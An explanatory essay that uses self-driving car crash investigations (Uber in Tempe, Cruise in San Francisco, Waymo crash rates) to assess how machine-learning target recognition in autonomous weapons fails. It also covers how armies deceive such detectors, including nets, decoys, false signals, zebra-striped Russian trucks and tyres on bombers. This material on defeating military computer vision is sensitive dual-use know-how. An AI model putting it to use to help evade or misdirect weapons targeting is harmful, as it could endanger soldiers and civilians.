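# What driving crashes can show about weapons that face deliberate deception

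## Why are driving crashes used as evidence about autonomous weapons?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. This includes some fairly simple machines, such as the many air-defence systems that fire at anything whose speed and path fall within preset limits. Newer weapons rely on machine learning. Developers train software on example images of tanks or rocket launchers, and the software then searches live video for similar objects. Self-driving cars find pedestrians and lorries in much the same way. They operate in public, where a crash can lead to a police report, a lawsuit and a filing with a regulator, while armies publish very little about how often their systems fail. So people who want to know how a machine-learning weapon will go wrong have often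 looked at cars.

Driving crashes are an imperfect comparison for autonomous weapons because almost nobody on a road wants the car's software to fail. Soldiers on a battlefield use deception against anyone trying to find and kill them. They drape vehicles in netting, park dummies in fields and broadcast false navigation signals.

### From sensor data to a braking car or a diving drone

A camera frame reaches a computer as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. Many self-driving cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The most important software here is the detector, which finds objects in this data and gives each a class and a confidence score, such as "pedestrian, 94%". Developers train the detector on a large set of images labelled by people, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Training adjusts the detector's internal numbers until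 its labels mostly agree with the human ones. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that this method's failures are very hard to predict because no set of labelled images can contain every situation.

Developers also choose a threshold, and the software drops every detection that scores below it. The remaining detections go into a world model, a constantly updated map of the objects around the car. Cummings described the later steps in a chapter of Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018). The car's computer estimates where each nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist will be in the next few seconds, works out where paths might cross, and picks an action. Control software then steers or brakes.

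Ukraine's defence ministry has described the equivalent steps for its long-range strike drones (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). An operator flies the drone to a designated part of the map, then onboard computers take over. Because jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable, the computers fix the drone's position by comparing roads, rivers and landforms in the camera image with stored satellite pictures. When something in the live video fits a trained pattern of military equipment, recognition software places a tracking marker on it, locks on, and steers the drone down in a dive.

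The ministry's description does not mention an operator approving the target after the handover, but not long before, humans normally did so. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, found that Ukrainian forces left engagement decisions to humans and used AI for tasks such as recognition and navigation.

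The car and the drone share the middle of this process, where a detector turns pixels into labelled objects. A car's software then steers away from what the detector finds, while a drone's software steers into it. This reverses the consequences of mistakes. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, whereas a phantom obstacle usually causes a needless stop, which is dangerous if another car is close behind. If a drone's detector misses a tank, the tank can keep fighting, but if the detector mislabels another object as a tank, the drone hits that object.

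### Two kinds of error, and inputs unlike the training data

A false negative is a real object that the detector misses. In 2016 a driver died in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, after the software failed to pick out the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a March 2026 Air Force Times report that automatic targeting on the battlefield catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. That is one manufacturer's estimate, with no count of targets to support it, but he sells such drones and has little reason to exaggerate their misses.

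A false positive occurs when a detector reports an object that is absent or is actually something else. A familiar example on the road is phantom braking, when a car brakes hard for a shadow or for nothing identifiable. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes a possible military counterpart in combat footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone from January 2024. The drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show whether the detector misidentified the debris as a vehicle or the tracking software lost its lock.

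ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains that making a detector less prone to false positives can cause it to miss more real objects. If a weapon's designers raise the threshold score required for an attack, the weapon should hit fewer wrong objects but miss more half-hidden tanks. A false positive may send a missile into an inflatable tank or into a family's van. The detector makes the same kind of error in both cases, but only the second kills civilians. Missed targets, attacks on decoys and attacks on civilians therefore need to be counted separately.

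Much depends on the detector's training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations in the data it learned from. For a robotaxi fleet that has worked in only one city, that data covers the city's streets and buses. For a military system, it may include many overhead pictures from satellites and drones but very few from other angles because, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), armies had no use for the other angles and so did not collect them.

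An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data, whether by accident or by design. In March 2023, a robotaxi from the company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise attributed the crash to a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar readings that placed it correctly. The Defense One report describes a military case, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. The program first received angled views from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then switched to a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson estimated that the program was right about 25 percent of the time in this second test, while its own confidence was 90 percent.

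That second number should worry anyone who plans to use the confidence score as a safeguard, because a threshold only filters out errors with low scores, and these had high ones. Still, nobody had tried to fool either system. A longer bus was enough to confuse the robotaxi, and a steeper camera angle was enough to confuse the missile recogniser.

### Cummings's case for learning from cars

The fullest statement of the argument from cars to weapons is Cummings's February 2026 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*. She argues that because militaries do not disclose performance problems in the AI they deploy, policymakers cannot tell where to draw red lines or which problems deserve their attention. She uses car crashes as a substitute for the missing military data because the US road-safety regulator requires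 companies to report crashes that occur while some form of automation is engaged, and operations in San Francisco alone have produced a large record. She sorts those crashes into missed detections, possible false detections, planning mistakes and unexpected actions by other people.

She extends the argument to weapons because they share technology with the cars. Computer vision, she writes, is a cornerstone of lethal autonomous weapons, and it has the same limits in both uses. It matches patterns and performs poorly when a scene differs from its training data. She expects weapons to show "similar reliability issues", including false detections, poor handling of uncertainty, faulty plans and latent faults that nobody finds until the system is in use. Much of her argument depends on the latent faults. By her account, developers had anticipated only the rarer kinds of crash, and the more common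 kinds emerged after the cars were on real streets. An army that tests its weapons only in simulation could likewise miss common failures until the weapons are used in combat, where the consequences could be worse.

She therefore wants countries to build physical test ranges for military AI, agree on specific test protocols in place of vague guidelines, and have people certify systems before use. Certification matters to her because supervision will not be enough. Today's robotaxis still rely on remote human operators, she points out, and weapons move too fast for that kind of help. She looks to the United Nations, NATO and willing states to organise the work, since the US government has cut its own staff for testing AI.

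She rejects a general ban as impractical, arguing that the AI in a weapon is the same AI that runs a smart-home device or plans an airliner's route. But she calls generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, highly unsuitable for weapons, and a separate 2025 paper of hers is titled *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*. Her evidence on this point comes largely from tests of GPT-4-generation models, which are no guide to the abilities of current ones, but the argument about detectors does not depend on those tests.

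Her account of the military side needs two qualifications. She writes that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based, which would limit how far lessons from learned detectors apply to weapons. That may be true of the world's arsenals overall, but Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted by The Kyiv Independent, counts more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision in active battlefield use. Some performance figures have also become public despite the secrecy. Besides the Air Force test, Air Force Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven, the American military's targeting and intelligence platform, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Such figures come out one at a time, with little about the images behind them or which errors the software made,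 so they can't replace a crash register.

The larger omission is that Cummings does not discuss how an enemy might mislead a weapon, whether by camouflage, decoys, spoofing (sending a sensor false signals that it accepts as real) or any other means. Her closest category is unexpected actions by others, but those others are drivers and pedestrians who want to avoid a collision. She does write that the weaknesses of cars are "amplified in military contexts", but the reason she gives is that the stakes are higher and the margin for error smaller. The omission is odd for a former fighter pilot. It also affects her remedy, because a test range where nobody tries to fool the weapon would reveal no more than the road does about how it responds to deception.

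### Others had noticed the missing opponent

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had made this point ten years earlier in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published that February, before the fatal Autopilot crash. He listed hacking and "enemy behavioral manipulation", along with ordinary malfunctions and software errors, among the things that could turn a large number of weapons on friendly forces. He also drew on the example of cars to argue that automation may well outperform people under normal conditions but fail badly when something pushes it beyond the bounds of its programming. On the road this usually happens by bad luck, but in war an opponent is deliberately trying to cause it.

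Days after news of the Autopilot crash broke, Manaugh (2016) wrote in *Robot War and the Future of Perceptual Deception*, a post on his architecture site BLDGBLOG, that engineers could study the accident to prevent another, while people facing military robots could study it to cause one. The trailer had gone undetected against the Florida sky, which suggested how other things could be hidden from machines. Manaugh imagined cities fitted out with light-absorbing fabrics, mirrors, projections and smoke. He had some evidence that such measures work, because a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech had told him that laser-guided robots found corridors lined with rubber sheeting almost impossible to navigate, and that mirrors made the researcher's robots behave as if there were more rooms behind the glass. *The machine readable roadway* (Shelley, 2016), published a day after Manaugh's post, commented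 that the trailer had been, in a way, camouflaged.

Manaugh treated a crash as a set of instructions that an attacker could follow. Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, was more interested in what happens after someone follows them. In Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI in War*, from 2019, he observed that, terrorism aside, "no one is trying to game the system and make the car crash". A carmaker can therefore test for long distances on ordinary roads and basically finish the design. An army has few wars to practise in, and its enemy will look for situations its testers overlooked. Each side will then keep developing countermeasures to the other's. On this view, a weapon's record goes out of date in a way that a car's does not, because the people the weapon threatens respond to it.

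The ICRC reached a similar position after it convened robotics and AI experts in 2018 to draw lessons from civilian systems. It noted that researchers could already make image-recognition software misread a stop sign by putting small stickers on it. It called this a significant problem even on city streets, where most people are not trying to fool the software, and wrote that the problem would be "exponentially worse" in armed conflict. The ICRC gives no figure for this, and "exponentially" here expresses alarm rather than a measurement.

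### Three claims inside one analogy

Someone who points to a car crash as evidence about weapons could mean any of the following:

1. Weapons with learned detectors will fail in the same kinds of ways as cars.
2. They will fail about as often as cars.
3. They will fail at least as often as cars, because an enemy adds deliberate failures to the accidental ones. Road rates are then a minimum.

The claim about kinds of failure is the easiest to support, since a few cases can show that a kind exists. Matviyuk's missed targets, the Lancet in the debris and the Air Force's missile recogniser all resemble failures seen in driving. But crash records cannot provide a complete list. If some failures happen only when a person designs an input to cause them, no amount of ordinary driving will reveal them.

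Cummings does not make the much stronger claim that autonomous weapons would fail about as often as self-driving cars. A failure rate requires defining the kind of failure and counting the opportunities for it, and a mile of San Francisco traffic is hard to equate with one pass over a treeline. There is also clear reason to expect the rates to differ. Defense One's report notes that a car company can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side, in all conditions, but nobody can do the same with Russian or Chinese missile launchers.

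The idea of a minimum is the most appealing because it would give a cautious estimate of something secret from free public data. It holds only if the rest of the weapon's job is at least as hard as driving, and sometimes it won't be. A robotaxi has to handle whatever happens on the street, while a commander can reserve a weapon for open water or a massed armoured attack. Matviyuk himself considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives where the targets are not camouflaged. According to CSIS, Ukrainian recognition software can also counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, if its makers keep updating it with fresh data from the front.

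It is unclear which kind of weapon failure driving crashes could set a minimum for. Netting that hides a tank from a drone increases the number of missed targets, but it may not change how many decoys or civilians the drone hits.

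## How does driving perception fail when nobody is trying to fool it?

We need to know how a detector fails without deception to judge how much deception adds to its failures. Two driving crashes are especially useful because investigators reconstructed them almost second by second. In both, the car's sensors detected the victim well before the impact, and much of what went wrong happened between detecting her and deciding what to do.

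### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and there was no crosswalk where she crossed. The software was driving at about 44 mph while an Uber employee supervised from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to work out how the software had labelled the woman and where it had expected her to go.

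| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
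| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, collision imminent |

Radar first detected her from about 350 feet away, and the system kept detecting her until the impact. But it labeled her incorrectly, which made its predictions wrong, so this was not a simple false negative.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle already in one. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed it would stay still. The woman was walking towards the Volvo's lane, and a few of her past positions would have shown this, but the software kept changing her label and discarding them. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software expected her to travel along the neighbouring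 lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

According to the NTSB, the software never labelled her a pedestrian, because she was away from a crosswalk and Uber had not designed the software to consider jaywalkers. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Stopping in time already required harder braking than Uber allowed, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to soften a collision. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit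 the pedestrian at about 39 mph. Much like raising a detection threshold, the delay was meant to guard against false alarms but also slowed the response to a real hazard.

The NTSB named the driver, not the software, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The driver had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

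Uber then rewrote the parts that had failed. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and braked without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. A company's simulation of a single crash is weak evidence about how the software would handle other pedestrians, but it supports the diagnosis. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, although by then it was testing at 25 mph or less.

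### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash, found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, went through Exponent's timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and found that the robotaxi stopped tracking the woman two seconds before hitting her, shortly after the other car had struck her, and recognised her only intermittently after that.

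The robotaxi eventually braked for an unidentified obstacle, without recognizing that it was a person. Its bodywork partly hid the woman from the lidar, which contributed to the software mistaking a frontal collision for a side impact. Her legs stayed in view of a side camera the whole time the car was dragging her, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

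Other failures were in planning. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It then predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them, but did not consider that they might collide. Braking as soon as she came back into its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided her completely. After the crash, the software chose to pull over because it had mistakenly registered a side impact, and the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for remote staff to intervene. That perception error led directly to a harmful plan, but Koopman argues that the plan was unsafe anyway, because the car had recently tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost track of her.

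Cruise recalled the software the following month. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Cruise stated in its recall notice that the fault could recur after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

### Half of all crashes, or half of the labels?

Two crashes can show how perception fails but not which failures are common. To estimate how common each kind is, Cummings relies on 2023 crash reports from California, which she analysed with Ben Bauchwitz. Their paper, *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, sorted crashes into the four kinds that Cummings later applied to weapons. In her 2026 paper, possible false detections account for 50 percent of crashes, unexpected actions by others for 33 percent, missed detections for 10 percent and planning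 mistakes for 7 percent.

The text of Cummings's paper gives no sample size, which matters most for the small categories. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, counted 224 crashes in the United States in 2023 involving cars built to drive themselves without a human at the wheel. Their count, in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), excludes duplicate reports, incidents off public roads and cases where a human was driving. If Cummings and Bauchwitz filtered the reports in roughly the same way, their 7 percent represents at most about 16 crashes.

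The percentages also make the categories look more separate than they are. Cummings treats missed and false detections as perception problems, and the other two kinds as planning problems. She gives the Cruise dragging as the best example of unexpected actions by others, which would make it a planning problem, even though the robotaxi lost track of the woman and misread the impact. Her account of the crash is hard to reconcile with Koopman's. She writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead. In Koopman's timeline, the car predicted 7.7 seconds ahead that the woman would cross its lane, but its collision checker raised an alarm only 0.41 seconds before impact.

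The 50 percent figure needs the most care because it makes false positives look like the dominant failure of machine vision. Cummings infers it from rear-end collisions. Other vehicles hit the self-driving car from behind in half of the crashes, compared with around 30 percent of crashes among human drivers. She concludes that the cars were braking for obstacles that weren't there and surprising the drivers behind.

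Phantom braking surely caused some of these crashes. It is a documented fault, and she wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models by May 2022, though those cars have driver assistance and are not robotaxis. A self-driving car may also be hit from behind when it brakes sharply for a real pedestrian or waits at a red light. The self-driving car was standing still in 429 of the 736 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' full sample, which runs from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Rear-end crashes with the automated car stopped were also the largest group in a newer Californian dataset that reaches March 2026. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a ChatGPT model to extract the details and put 266 of the 970 crashes in this group. These numbers don't rule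 out her explanation, because a car that had just stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there would also count as stationary, but many of the crashes could be the result of ordinary tailgating.

Comparing shares can also mislead because if a self-driving car rarely hits anything itself, the crashes that other people cause will make up more of its total, even if it brakes perfectly. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, is an example. By Teoh and colleagues' count, other vehicles hit driverless Waymos from behind in 13 of their 64 more serious crashes, about 20 percent, compared with about 11 percent for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's share is almost twice as high, but per million miles, other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo 0.26 times and a human-driven car 0.43 times, which is 40 percent less often for the Waymo. With only 13 crashes, the estimate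 is imprecise, and its confidence interval just includes no difference. Still, it is far below the doubled rate of rear-end collisions that Cummings reported for self-driving cars in 2023.

The 50 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of crashes that came from phantom braking with another car close behind. Finding the true share would require comparing what each car's software had detected when it braked with what was on the road. The 50 percent also can't be used as a false-positive rate, because a car that brakes for a shadow on an empty street doesn't cause a crash.

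### Errors that never become crashes

Uber's record before the fatal Tempe crash shows that a list of crashes can miss a serious software fault. From September 2016 until that crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car, 25 times from behind. Two more were vandalism by a passing pedestrian. In one of the remaining two, the Uber car hit a bent bollard; in the other, a driver who had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle hit a parked car. None of these incidents pointed to a fault in tracking pedestrians. Yet the fleet had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times, and its drivers routinely met jaywalkers. Presumably the software mislabelled some of them too, but they got out of the way in time or the driver was watching the road. The death in Tempe required the software fault,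 bad timing and a distracted driver together. Crash counts measure how often such things coincide, which may be far less often than the software goes wrong.

Disengagement reports record when a driver or the system itself switches the automation off, so they can reveal some of the errors that end harmlessly. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed such reports to classify the causes of disengagements. But driverless robotaxis have nobody on board to take over, so fewer of these reports are available as the technology spreads.

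Companies also write the crash reports themselves. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some entirely. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise briefed NHTSA and other officials without mentioning the dragging aloud. A law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise had relied on showing a video, and poor internet connections probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing it clearly. Without the full video, the crash would have looked like bad luck for a robotaxi that had braked hard.

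### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Cummings's percentages are shares of the crashes that happened, so they don't measure how often self-driving cars crash. Measuring that requires mileage, which companies do not have to publish. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and Teoh and colleagues used it in July 2026 for the newest independent comparison with human drivers. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They compared Waymo's remaining crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways.

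Between 2021 and 2024, driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 percent lower, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49, though Waymo's figure is based on only 14 crashes. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, found a crash rate 55 percent lower than human drivers'.

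Some of Waymo's advantage comes from how it uses its cars. Nearly half of its 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars spent more of their time on slow streets. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had no occupants who could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's record includes no deaths, but this is weak evidence because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain the entire two-thirds gap, and studies using other methods have reached similar conclusions.

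Cummings rejects the comparison. "Any claims that AI is a better driver than humans are false", she writes, because every company relies on remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck. That is a fair objection to crediting the software alone, but it explains little of the lower crash rate, because remote staff cannot brake for a child who runs into the road. At Cruise, staff in Arizona connected to the car in the seconds after it had hit the woman. The more reasonable conclusion is that Waymo's service as a whole, including its remote staff and its choice of streets, has fewer crashes than human drivers do. The crash rate doesn't measure how accurate the cars' detectors are, since cautious driving can make up for a good deal of poor perception.

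The cars still make perception errors. According to Cummings, Waymos have hit poles and gates and driven into flooded roads, even though they carry lidar. Lidar cannot measure water depth and has blind spots for long, thin objects. Waymo also had to recall its entire fleet in December 2025 because its cars kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Cummings classes this as a planning mistake, arguing that the cars saw the buses correctly but did the wrong thing. Nobody was injured, so the fault would not have shown up in a comparison of injury rates.

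### Why repairs last on the road

Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while its driverless mileage more than quadrupled. There were only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so some of the fall could be due to chance or a change in where the cars drove. But there is good reason to expect crash rates to fall as a fleet gains experience, because a company that finds a fault can correct it in every car at once, and the correction keeps working. Once Uber changed its software to keep a pedestrian's tracking history, it would do so for every later jaywalker, and pedestrians did not look for a new way to cross that would confuse the tracker again.

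Roads change as cities buy new buses, people take up electric scooters, and construction crews move lanes. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that companies must keep updating their models for this reason, and the Cruise robotaxi that misjudged an articulated bus shows what can happen otherwise. Apart from occasional deliberate interference, though, these changes aren't meant to fool robotaxis, and next year's traffic will mostly resemble this year's. Repairing the fault behind a tenth of past crashes should therefore prevent about a tenth of future ones.

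## How do armies deceive machine vision, and how well does it work?

In war, unlike in traffic, an enemy arranges some of what sensors detect. Deliberate deception means changing what a sensor receives to mislead its user. Armies did this long before drones carried cameras, and much of what they now do to hide from drones would also work against a soldier with binoculars.

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes deception that makes an enemy less certain from deception that makes him certain of the wrong thing. Netting over a tank leaves an observer unsure whether anything is there, while an inflatable tank makes him think he sees a real one. For a detector, the netting can cause a false negative and the inflatable a false positive.

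In American doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, the target of deception is the enemy's decision-maker, and his sensors are a way of reaching him. When a weapon selects its own targets, no person makes that decision at the moment of attack, so fooling the software may be enough.

| Method | What it acts on | Intended error | Does it depend on machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, branches, tree cover | Cameras, and heat sensors if the net blocks heat | Missed target | No |
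| Striped paint, tyres on wings | Cameras | Missed target | Largely, though tyres may also upset simpler image matching |
| Inflatable vehicles, mannequins | Cameras | Attack on a decoy | No |
| False heat, radar or radio signals | Heat sensors, radar, radio receivers | Attack on a decoy, or a wrong belief about where forces are | No |
| False navigation signals | Satellite-navigation receivers | Missed target, or a strike in the wrong place | No |

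Most reports from Ukraine establish only that someone attempted a deception. A photograph of a striped truck, for example, proves that somebody painted it. To know whether the paint worked, we would need to compare how drones responded to striped trucks and plain ones.

### Nets and cover

Concealment works on both people and software by keeping information from reaching the sensor. It may affect software more if the training images contained few half-covered vehicles. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone-maker, was describing this kind of concealment when he estimated how many targets automatic targeting misses.

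Older experimental evidence comes from several American military studies of the 1980s and 1990s, summarised in a US Army manual. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, quotes the manual's finding that camouflage, concealment and deception "greatly reduced correct target attacks", particularly when the defenders also used decoys. The summary does not give the size of the effect. People presumably did most of the looking at that time, so the studies are better evidence about human observers than about learned detectors.

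### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

The best-known recent attempt to exploit machine learning itself began at the end of May 2026. Photographs showed Russian Ural and Kamaz trucks covered in white stripes, including the tyres. Ukraine had been sending Hornets, US-made attack drones that reportedly cost $6,000 each, against Russian supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The drones had destroyed dozens of trucks, fuel tankers and military vehicles on the southern highways to Crimea, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines*.

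The pattern recalls the dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Newdick (2026) explains in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that dazzle made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope, though it did not hide the ship. The stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to a person, but they may stop software from recognising it.

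Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, explained why to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. In training, the algorithm learns for itself which colours, textures and patterns go with each label. For Russian vehicles, dark green paint and the invasion's "Z" symbol would be obvious cues. Stripes hide a truck's usual colours and texture but not its shape, so the detector may give the truck too low a score to report it.

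Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images the classifier was trained on. He expected any one paint job to work only briefly. Ukraine would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern "and the cycle starts again". A company that repairs a robotaxi's software doesn't face an opponent trying to defeat the repair.

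A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, though he would not give specifics. RFE/RL also suggested that the patterns might already be evolving, because a truck with black-and-white swirls had appeared after the first zebra stripes. This is weaker evidence of such a contest. Newdick's article of 1 June showed both designs only days after the first photographs, which left little time for Ukraine to collect images and retrain its models, and for Russian crews to notice and respond. Different units may have been trying different patterns.

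Humphreys's cycle also depends on each new pattern requiring new photographs. Newdick points out that developers can train recognition software quickly in a digital environment. For instance, they could render the same truck in thousands of random patterns, which should push the detector to rely more on shape. Newdick doubts that this would work against an endless supply of patterns, and nobody has published a test on these trucks. He also notes that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. In a France 24 report that Modern Ghana republished as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns that software trained too aggressively to find the stripes might begin to flag similar-looking things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

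The paint may matter little if the drone also detects heat. Marijan says Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal imaging, and stripes do not change an engine's heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says much also depends on how the software combines data from the two sensors and whether the Russians use thermal camouflage too.

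A Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, said on 3 June that the paint would not stop his regiment in any way. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", he said, in remarks reported in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he had good reason to discourage the Russians from painting more trucks. A Russian military blogger was also sceptical, which is more interesting because his own side uses the disguise, but he was guessing too and said that only combat would tell. The experts who think the paint could work are reasoning from how detectors learn, and none of them cites a counted hit or miss on a painted truck.

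Published combat videos will tend to make striped paint look less effective than it is, so they will not easily settle how well it works. A video of a burning striped truck would prove that the disguise failed once, but nobody would post footage from a drone that flew over a striped truck without detecting it.

### Who authorised the strikes?

The Brave1 spokesman said that a human always authorises drone strikes and that AI helps with parts of the process. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a July note from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, likewise describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote human operators. Other accounts describe the Hornet as more independent. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* reports April footage of a Hornet with an automated targeting system striking trucks, and some experts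 have suggested that it can find and attack targets without any help.

These accounts may be more consistent than the headline implies. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which an operator selects an object that the AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies itself into it. By that description, a person chooses the target, while software does much of the searching and all of the final steering. One operator could then oversee several drones.

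Newdick thinks the stripes are mainly meant to prevent detection during the search. An operator watching a single video feed would notice a zebra-striped truck at once. An operator monitoring several drones and waiting for the software to flag something might never look at it. A human would still have to authorise an attack in both cases, but in the second they would only review what the software had flagged, which is too late to catch a truck it had missed.

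### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers parked with old tyres spread over their wings and fuselages. The likely purpose was to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored images of the target. Even a simple program that makes this comparison without machine learning could go wrong if tyres break up the outline of the wing.

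In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI models and data. With tyres on top of the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". This is the strongest official statement that a disguise seen in this war affects machine-learning software. Newdick's publication, TWZ, had guessed the purpose a year earlier and treats her remark as confirmation. The remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse these models, but Moore gave no error rate and named no weapon that had missed a bomber because of tyres, so it doesn't establish that they saved any aircraft.

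According to Newdick, she also worried that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time adapting computer vision to one trick and gain very little once a new one arrived.

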